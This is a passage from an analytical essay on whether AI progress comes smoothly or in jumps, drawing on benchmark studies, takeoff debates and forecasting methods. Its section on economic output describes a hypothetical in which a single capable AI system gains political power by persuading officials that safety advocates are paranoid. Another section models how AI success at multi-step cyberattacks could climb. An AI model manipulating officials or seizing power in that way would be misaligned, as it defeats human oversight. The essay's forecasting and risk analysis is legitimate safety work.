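A better AI gets further before it fails, which raises the whole curve without changing its slope. This matches the similar gains on short and long tasks.

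The slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ. If σ were the same in both studies and γ were 1 for METR's tasks, a slope of −0.27 instead of −1.08 would mean that γ is about 0.25 for ordinary office work. But γ could also be 1 in both studies, with σ four times as large in the MIT data. Large differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length could explain the larger σ, and they also flattened METR's curves in Zhao's analysis.

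If the chains are short, models can take several generations to go from usually failing a single task to usually succeeding at it. If the tasks just vary in difficulty, models may still go quickly from failure to success on each one, and the average rises gradually because this happens at different times. Repeated attempts by the same model at the same task could help tell these two readings apart. The MIT survey instead collected replies from five different models for each example.

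So the study supports gradual improvement in the average over many tasks, but it can't show how any single task improves. A worker whose job consists of dozens of text tasks would probably see a gradual change, but someone paid mainly for one task might not. The survey also includes no model released after August 2025, so it doesn't cover the large steps of 2026.

### Possible reasons for the gap

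Errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curve, because some tasks labelled as long would really be short. Mertens and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the task lengths in a simulation that began with METR's slope of −1.08. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. People rarely misjudge how long work takes by that much, and a steeper starting slope would require even larger errors.

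Errors in the ratings are harder to rule out. If raters misjudged good and bad replies equally often, they would have to get about a third of the replies wrong to turn METR's combined slope into a drop of only 6.6 points. If their only mistake was accepting bad work, they would have to accept about half of the bad replies. Both rates are high for people who know the job, though survey raters may miss errors that show up only when someone uses the work.

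Rater carelessness does not seem to be the cause, since raters who passed all four attention checks produced a slope of −0.267 and those who failed one produced −0.272. But careful raters could still miss hidden mistakes. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program or an expert can check, so a mistake is more likely to count.

The choice of tasks explains little of the difference between the METR and MIT slopes. METR's set includes very short tasks that nearly every model gets right, which could steepen the curve, but removing the shortest ones changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Subject matter doesn't explain the difference either, since computing and mathematical jobs, the closest match to METR's tasks, had a slope of −0.29 in the MIT data, almost the same as all jobs together. About half of the 22 occupation groups had a clear decline, with slopes from −0.14 to −0.39, and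 the researchers couldn't distinguish the other slopes from zero.

That leaves the format as the most likely main cause. In the MIT survey, a prompt of about 150 words had to contain everything the AI needed, and the AI gave one reply of at most 700 words. The AI systems METR tests work on a computer, where they run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, so an early mistake can spoil hours of later work. A person who spends forty hours on a task may spend much of that time finding information, opening files and talking to colleagues. The MIT prompts removed those parts, which probably removed many of the steps that depend on earlier ones.

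Mertens and colleagues expect the word limit to have the opposite effect and make the curve steeper, because it should hurt replies on long tasks most. They also note that 84% of replies were under 600 words, so the limit rarely mattered. Their argument about the limit is fair, but it doesn't address the use of self-contained prompts. They acknowledge that their design leaves out tasks that depend on software or repeated contact with people. The clearest test would be to give AI systems the same tasks in both formats and have the same experts rate the results.

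### Exploiting software flaws

Broad indexes can also hide a large gain in one skill. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put Anthropic's April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only about three months ahead. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, but this does little to smooth the index because the benchmarks mostly measure one ability, turning a known flaw into a working attack.

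The gain came largely from four sets of tests that still had room for improvement. Mythos Preview already scored close to the maximum on two older benchmarks, so they could barely measure its lead. Some testers had also used an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were level. The later version, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations, was much stronger.

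Success on long cyberattacks improved more than success on single challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "capture the flag" exercises, where the goal is to break into one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and on simulated networks that take many steps to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports "continued improvement" on the exercises and "significant improvement" on the simulations. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it before. A metric that requires every step to succeed would behave this way if accuracy per step had improved moderately.

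It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

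An attacker must both find flaws and exploit them. If models could already find flaws but rarely exploit them, improving exploitation would raise the success rate of complete attacks much more than it would raise the average of the two skills. The number of flaws found per dollar might not jump even though the danger had risen sharply.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fits the existing trend once one accounts for its larger size, but that the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a break in the trend. On this view, capability rises smoothly with model size, and there was a sudden jump over time because Anthropic made a larger increase in size in one release.

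The best test of the hypothesis here would compare Mythos Preview's lead on the cyber index with its lead on the general index at the same date. Epoch AI's cyber analysis doesn't make that comparison, so it shows a jump in a narrow skill but not whether the broad average jumped less.

### Hundreds of mathematics problems in one day

Some components of mathematics can't improve gradually by the usual standard, because a theorem either has a proof or doesn't, and partial progress counts for little. But the number of solved problems is a sum over thousands of such components, so by simple arithmetic it should rise smoothly.

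On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, but this hardly changed the total. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

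Such a jump would be practically impossible if the components were independent. If 372 of 4,000 problems were solved in a year at unrelated times, about one would be solved each day, and a day with eight or more would come about once in two centuries. The count jumped because one model had attempted all the problems and OpenAI published the results together. The model must have finished some proofs before others, so a chart of when it found each proof would be smoother than a chart of when they were published. But the first chart would probably still show a steep rise over a short period, because the same model found the proofs.

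The problems differed in difficulty. That model got a result on about 9% of them, so most were too hard for it or needed more than one attempt. If each of the next two models solved another 9%, the count would rise by the same amount from model to model but still jump at each release.

A count also gives every problem the same weight, though mathematicians care far more about some problems than others. If importance is as unequal as the sizes of firms, a few famous theorems would make up much of a total weighted by importance. That total would jump whenever someone proved one of them, even in a year with few other results.

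### What release dates do to an aggregate

Companies release models at intervals, so any metric based on released models rises in steps even if the underlying research progresses evenly. At the Epoch Capabilities Index's pace of 0.6 units a year, a company that releases a model every six months improves by 0.3 units with each release. If four equally advanced companies do this with evenly spaced releases, the highest score rises by 0.075 units every month and a half. If they all release in the same week, it rises by 0.3 units twice a year.

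None of these steps is a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because each one only brings the metric back to its trend line. But progress is lumpier when the companies release together, because the steps are four times as large.

Real model releases do cluster. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described eight days in which SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI all launched models. Over six weeks, the number of companies with a model scoring at least 51 on its index rose from two to six. Such a cluster need not raise the index's top score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, entered in third place. But the average score of each company's best model would have risen quickly, and customers would have quickly gained more choice.

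Delaying a model's announcement makes its jump ahead of the trend look smaller, even though the model's abilities stay the same. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend when Anthropic announced it in April. If Anthropic had waited until June, the trend would have moved on by two months, and the same model would have been only about five months ahead.

Companies also increasingly release models in stages, so one model can have several release dates. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cybersecurity experts. The earliest date is the right one for tracking what AI can do, but the date of general release matters more for its effect on most businesses.

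Google released Argon and Carbon two weeks apart, but it was probably developing both models at once, and the nine-point gain may have taken months. Plotting models by the date they finished training would separate the pace of research from the timing of launches, but companies often don't publish those dates.

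## What the pattern implies for forecasting AI

Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Katja Grace mostly agree that past technological progress was gradual, but they disagree about whether AI will follow that pattern and about which metric would show it.

### Four positions

Hanson thinks the lumpiness of AI progress determines how much warning people will get. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he supposed that human-level AI was two centuries away on average. If it needed one big discovery, it could arrive in any year with a chance of about 1 in 200, which he thought high enough to justify preparing at once. If it needed many small discoveries, it would arrive in two centuries, give or take 10%, and most preparation could wait. He expected many small discoveries, because big insights need lots of small complementary ones before they work, and because he thinks intelligence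 consists mostly of specialised tools. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but thought it fit the pattern of the previous 70 years of computing.

Christiano argues that when something is obviously valuable, many people work on it, and that in fields with a lot of spending most progress is gradual. He sees no good argument that AI is an exception. In comments on his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps, and that the share shrinks as people care more. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found a similar 16% for large robust discontinuities, in a sample her team had picked for jumps. The two figures are based on different definitions of a jump, so they agree only loosely.

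Christiano also has an explanation for technologies that seem to come from nowhere. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a small field nobody notices it until it takes the lead. In a big field, people invest heavily well before then, so a forecaster can see the new approach catching up. He isn't certain of this, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

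Yudkowsky expects AI progress to have a threshold. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he noted that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet humans can do vastly more. He took this as slight evidence that general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. If every gear is necessary, inventors can add nine of ten at a steady pace and see almost no result until they add the tenth.

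*Lumpiness*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that AI might need many small insights, each of which does little until the system crosses a threshold and suddenly improves a lot. Performance would then jump even though innovation was smooth. Hanson's evidence is mostly about the size of insights, so it can't rule this out, which weakens its support for his conclusion.

Yudkowsky's other reason is that AI doing AI research creates a feedback loop. In a simple model, each advance that people make leads to r further advances by AI, each of those leads to r more, and so on. Total progress is then 1/(1 − r) times what people would have achieved alone. This multiplier is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9, and unlimited once r reaches 1. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it was critical, so being close gave no useful warning. The same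 formula supports Christiano, since AI would already be multiplying progress severalfold before r reached 1. How long that period would last depends on how fast r rises, which the formula doesn't determine.

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a large jump in AI and found none that raised the chance above the base rate for technology in general, which they called extremely low, though they consider the question open. Grace's 2020 survey put that rate at about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 1% per decade, but it also found that 14% of all progress came in such jumps. AI has been moving much faster than most of the trends in the survey, so the share of progress seems the better guide. Grace also wrote that the survey made her think jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

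### Thresholds in what people can pay for

Two of the eleven arguments concern thresholds. One is that a small technical gain can bring a huge gain in value, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with a hypothetical case in which guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets fly slightly faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more.

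The reply works when the people who pay also benefit and can see the threshold coming, but it doesn't cover harm to others. If AI crosses a threshold that lets a criminal break into hospital networks, the company that developed it won't have spent more in anticipation of the damage, so nothing offsets the jump in harm.

The other argument is that a system must be good enough at everything before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some things. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might notice cyclists much better than any human driver. AI Impacts replies that the same should be true whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers do with navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every strength, because a human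 driver can't react at a computer's speed.

### Whether ideas average out before they matter

A commenter on the 2021 debate asked Christiano about new algorithms, which can suddenly cut the work needed for a large problem by a huge factor. Averaging smooths out such jumps only if they happen in parts that are small compared with AI as a whole, and the commenter saw no reason to be sure that they do.

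Christiano replied that big jumps are rare even in problems that few people work on, at least at the problem sizes people actually run. Researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm early and then improve it slowly. One of his exceptions involves a threshold. If the old algorithm guarantees 87% of the best possible result and the new one guarantees 92%, anyone who needs 90% sees a sudden improvement.

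The commenter offered sorting as a counterexample, but its history was more gradual than the textbook version. John von Neumann wrote down merge sort, a fast method, in 1945, but a machine that merged stacks of cards in order already existed in 1938, and the US census had sorted cards mechanically in 1890. The commenter then conceded that performance improves more continuously than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. This matches the earlier evidence that algorithms' worst-case running times jump while the software people use improves gradually.

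New ideas can still change the pace of progress without causing a large jump. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability have gained 6 points a year. A gain of 28 points takes two years at the faster rate and would take 4.7 years at the slower one.

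Another commenter objected that Christiano's rule depends on where one draws a field's boundaries. When the Wright brothers began, flight was a crowded field if it included balloons and airships, but few people were working on aeroplanes. After any jump, someone could say that the winning technology had been a neglected field of its own. A third participant answered that narrow fields should indeed be jumpier and that the jumps average out in broader ones. The objector found this sensible but asked how to weight the average. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, might look like a small step if progress were averaged over all branches of military technology, although its consequences were enormous.

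An average that weights all branches equally is a poor measure because a few branches can dominate the consequences, as a few firms dominate an economy. Christiano says he is predicting continuous growth in the performance of AI systems, not that the risk will emerge gradually.

### Whether a few abilities limit most tasks

The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagrees with Hanson about the components. He thinks humans can pick up many tasks quickly because of a few underlying abilities, such as learning from culture, and that almost every task needs these abilities at close to human level. Once AI reached that level, it would start to beat people at many tasks at about the same time.

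This would look more sudden if the tasks required similar levels of ability. Suppose a shared ability starts at 0 and improves by 5 points a year, and there are a hundred tasks. If the levels they require are spread evenly between 0 and 100, AI masters five tasks a year. If they all lie between 90 and 100, AI masters none for 18 years and all hundred in the next two. Shah dislikes counting the tasks on which AI beats people, because the count hardly moves until AI is nearly at human level. A measure of the shared ability would rise before then.

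AI Impacts doubts that human level is a single threshold, since people differ widely in skill and machines have different advantages on different tasks. Evidence from recent models suggests Shah is right about shared abilities, because one general dimension explains most of the differences between models across benchmarks. But the ability levels that tasks require seem well spread out for ordinary text work, as in the MIT survey, and closer together for the long computer tasks that METR uses.

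Shared abilities also affect who builds the systems. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many separate services, such as translation or software testing, each too narrow to be dangerous. Shah expected a single general agent to outperform such services at most tasks once someone could build one. Another critic, Richard Ngo, argued that if many services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine them into one system. Hanson considers this a new form of the old worry about giant firms, and points out that economists no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. General-purpose models so far support the critics' view, since one model now does translation, programming and much else.

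### Whether economic output is the right aggregate

Christiano defines a slow takeoff by world output, which is about as broad an aggregate as exists. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that world output could stay smooth until it is too late. He says forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

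The point of no return and faster growth may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to do a large share of human work more cheaply than people, and companies would have to design products, build factories and displace established rivals. One very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even at a cost of a million dollars a day. It might only need to persuade officials that the people calling for more safeguards were paranoid.

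Kokotajlo also offers a historical analogy, though he warns against relying heavily on such comparisons. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and did not start growing much faster until about 1850.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should pick up first. Kokotajlo replies that by the time AI has automated, say, 30% of human tasks, it may well have the skills to cause at least one kind of catastrophe. Another objection is that output is at least concrete and easy to measure. He would rather have a vaguer measure of the right thing, and thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better proxy than output.

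His argument shows that the point of no return could come before or after growth accelerates, and he says himself that it could come years after. This uncertainty alone matters for forecasting. Economic output weights each activity by what people spend on it, so an ability that matters because of the harm it can do may have almost no weight.

### Researchers who stop at the record

Some of the smoothness in AI benchmarks may come from how researchers behave. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals between a neural network's layers. It was a large advance, and later image-recognition systems would have performed much worse without it. But the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on the ImageNet contest only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspects that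 the researchers stopped improving their system once it beat the record.

If Greenblatt is right, a benchmark curve can be smooth because people publish as soon as they are slightly ahead. A project with other incentives, such as a secret one with a huge budget, might keep working and reveal a much larger gain. He acknowledges that residual networks were an exception, since they beat the record by a wide margin.

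Commenters raised two objections. The first was that the same incentives will still apply before human-level AI, when many people will be working for tiny gains on a fairly mature technology. The second was that an error rate near 5% leaves little room to improve, so the ImageNet curve had stopped tracking progress in AI. The second objection partly explains why the step was small, but it doesn't affect the general point, which applies today to companies that keep their best models private for months.

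### A procedure for forecasters

These arguments and the evidence from earlier sections suggest six steps for anyone forecasting an AI metric:

1. **Name the quantity that matters.** An employer may care about average quality over many tasks, and a security agency about the chance that a complete attack succeeds.
2. **Find out how its components combine.** Sums and averages dilute a single advance. Records ignore it until it takes the lead, and all-steps metrics can hide it until everything else works.
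3. **Check the largest share.** If one component dominates, forecast that one. In an all-steps metric, look for the weakest step.
4. **Look for a common factor.** If one model or one budget moves every component, counting components overstates how smooth the total will be.
5. **Look for thresholds on other dimensions,** such as price, range, reliability or legal permission. A technology that improves quickly while it waits to meet one will jump when it does.
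6. **Allow for release dates.** Find out when developers finished a model as well as when they announced it.

### Applying it to a broad index

A forecast of general ability a year from now could use Epoch AI's index, which includes 37 benchmarks according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In a plain average of 37 benchmarks, a 30-point jump on one would add only 0.8 points, so no single benchmark is likely to matter much.

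The common factor matters far more, because a new model takes all the tests at once. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made more than eight months' worth of progress on the index in two months. That is about six months ahead of trend, or 7 points at 14 points a year. A reasonable forecast for the coming year is therefore a gain of 14 points, give or take perhaps 7 depending on when one unusually strong release arrives.

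The larger uncertainty is the slope. If the whole field sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR found at Anthropic in late 2026, the gain would be 27 points. The slope also depends on what the index measures. Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress sped up on three measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on a fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before those models, so it could have missed a change.

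Thresholds hardly affect the index itself, but they affect what people can do with a model at a given score. A model that sets the record at its most expensive setting may cost too much for most users, and the models they can afford would then lag behind the index.

### Applying it to one long task

Suppose we want to forecast whether an AI system can carry out a cyberattack in which all 50 steps must succeed. We assume that errors are independent and that the error rate per step halves from each column of the table to the next.

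| Accuracy per step | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | 5% | 55% | 96% | Over 99% |

Accuracy per step is a better basis for a forecast than the success rate of whole attacks, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Forecasters can measure accuracy per step long before any attack succeeds, extrapolate it, and then use the product rule to convert it into a success rate for whole attacks.

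The answer depends on which quantity matters. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, and the chance of getting one rises from 5% to 55% when the error rate halves once. Someone who wants to rely on the system for routine work needs nearly every attempt to succeed, and about half still fail at 98.75% accuracy per step.

The forecaster also has to check for a weak step. If 49 steps succeed 98.75% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in 11% of attempts, compared with 53% if all 50 steps succeed 98.75% of the time.

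The climb is steeper still because the same model carries out every step. A release that cuts errors at each step to a quarter raises the success rate of a single attempt from 8% to 53% in one day. Cost is a separate threshold, since falling prices could make ten attempts affordable without any gain in accuracy. The developer may also have had the model for months before the public release, so the relevant date depends on who has access.

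### How dated forecasts have fared

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on only one clean test of their views. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

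Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, so he earned one bit of credit under the scoring they had discussed. Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit if no AI had won. He had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that it would be little evidence about whether crowded fields progress smoothly, since few people had invested in proving theorems by machine.

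The result is better evidence about how fast AI improves than about whether it improves in jumps. An AI system had already taken an intermediate step by reaching silver-medal standard in July 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. A medal requires a minimum total score, so whether an AI reaches it in a given year depends partly on which problems the organisers choose.

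Hanson's forecast has held up less well. He said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. AI now solves hundreds of open mathematical problems and speeds up the development of its successors, so a century looks far too long. His view that progress comes from many small steps could still be correct. But even if progress is smooth, predicting when AI will reach human level requires knowing how much progress is still needed and how fast it is happening, and he was relying on experienced researchers' sense that AI was not close.

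More recent forecasts have also been too slow. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, analysts expected slower progress after learning that over two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, which companies couldn't keep increasing so quickly without many more chips. *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted that task lengths, then growing about tenfold a year, would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra published her predictions for 2026 on January 14. Within weeks she wrote, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that her software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

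In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of Epoch AI's index. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

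Release dates affect whether this looks like a jump. Mowshowitz points out that someone who sees only public models can argue that Mythos was a one-time step and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks this argument fails once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models, and that the curve then shows a lasting acceleration.

AI Impacts said it would take the feedback argument more seriously if someone found strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. METR's finding is the best evidence so far that such a loop has started, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it. The evidence covers one company and about a year. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

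Bottlenecks might still appear. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's measured progress only doubled. The two figures cover different periods, and the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, but a gap would be expected if some of the work resists automation. Thomas Kwa of METR has discussed a strict version of this, in which tasks other than coding take half of researchers' time and nothing can speed them up or replace them. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double output.

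The forecast that has held up best predicted acceleration. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes AI systems that increasingly speed up AI research, and Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Forecasters who extended a smooth curve at its old slope did worse, although the broad index never made a very large jump.

It is still too early to judge the forecasts about economic growth. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20% (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). To rule out a rebound from a recession, output must also exceed its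 previous peak by 15%. At that rate, output per person would double in about five years, close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. On Kokotajlo's view, the point of no return could come before either side wins the bet.
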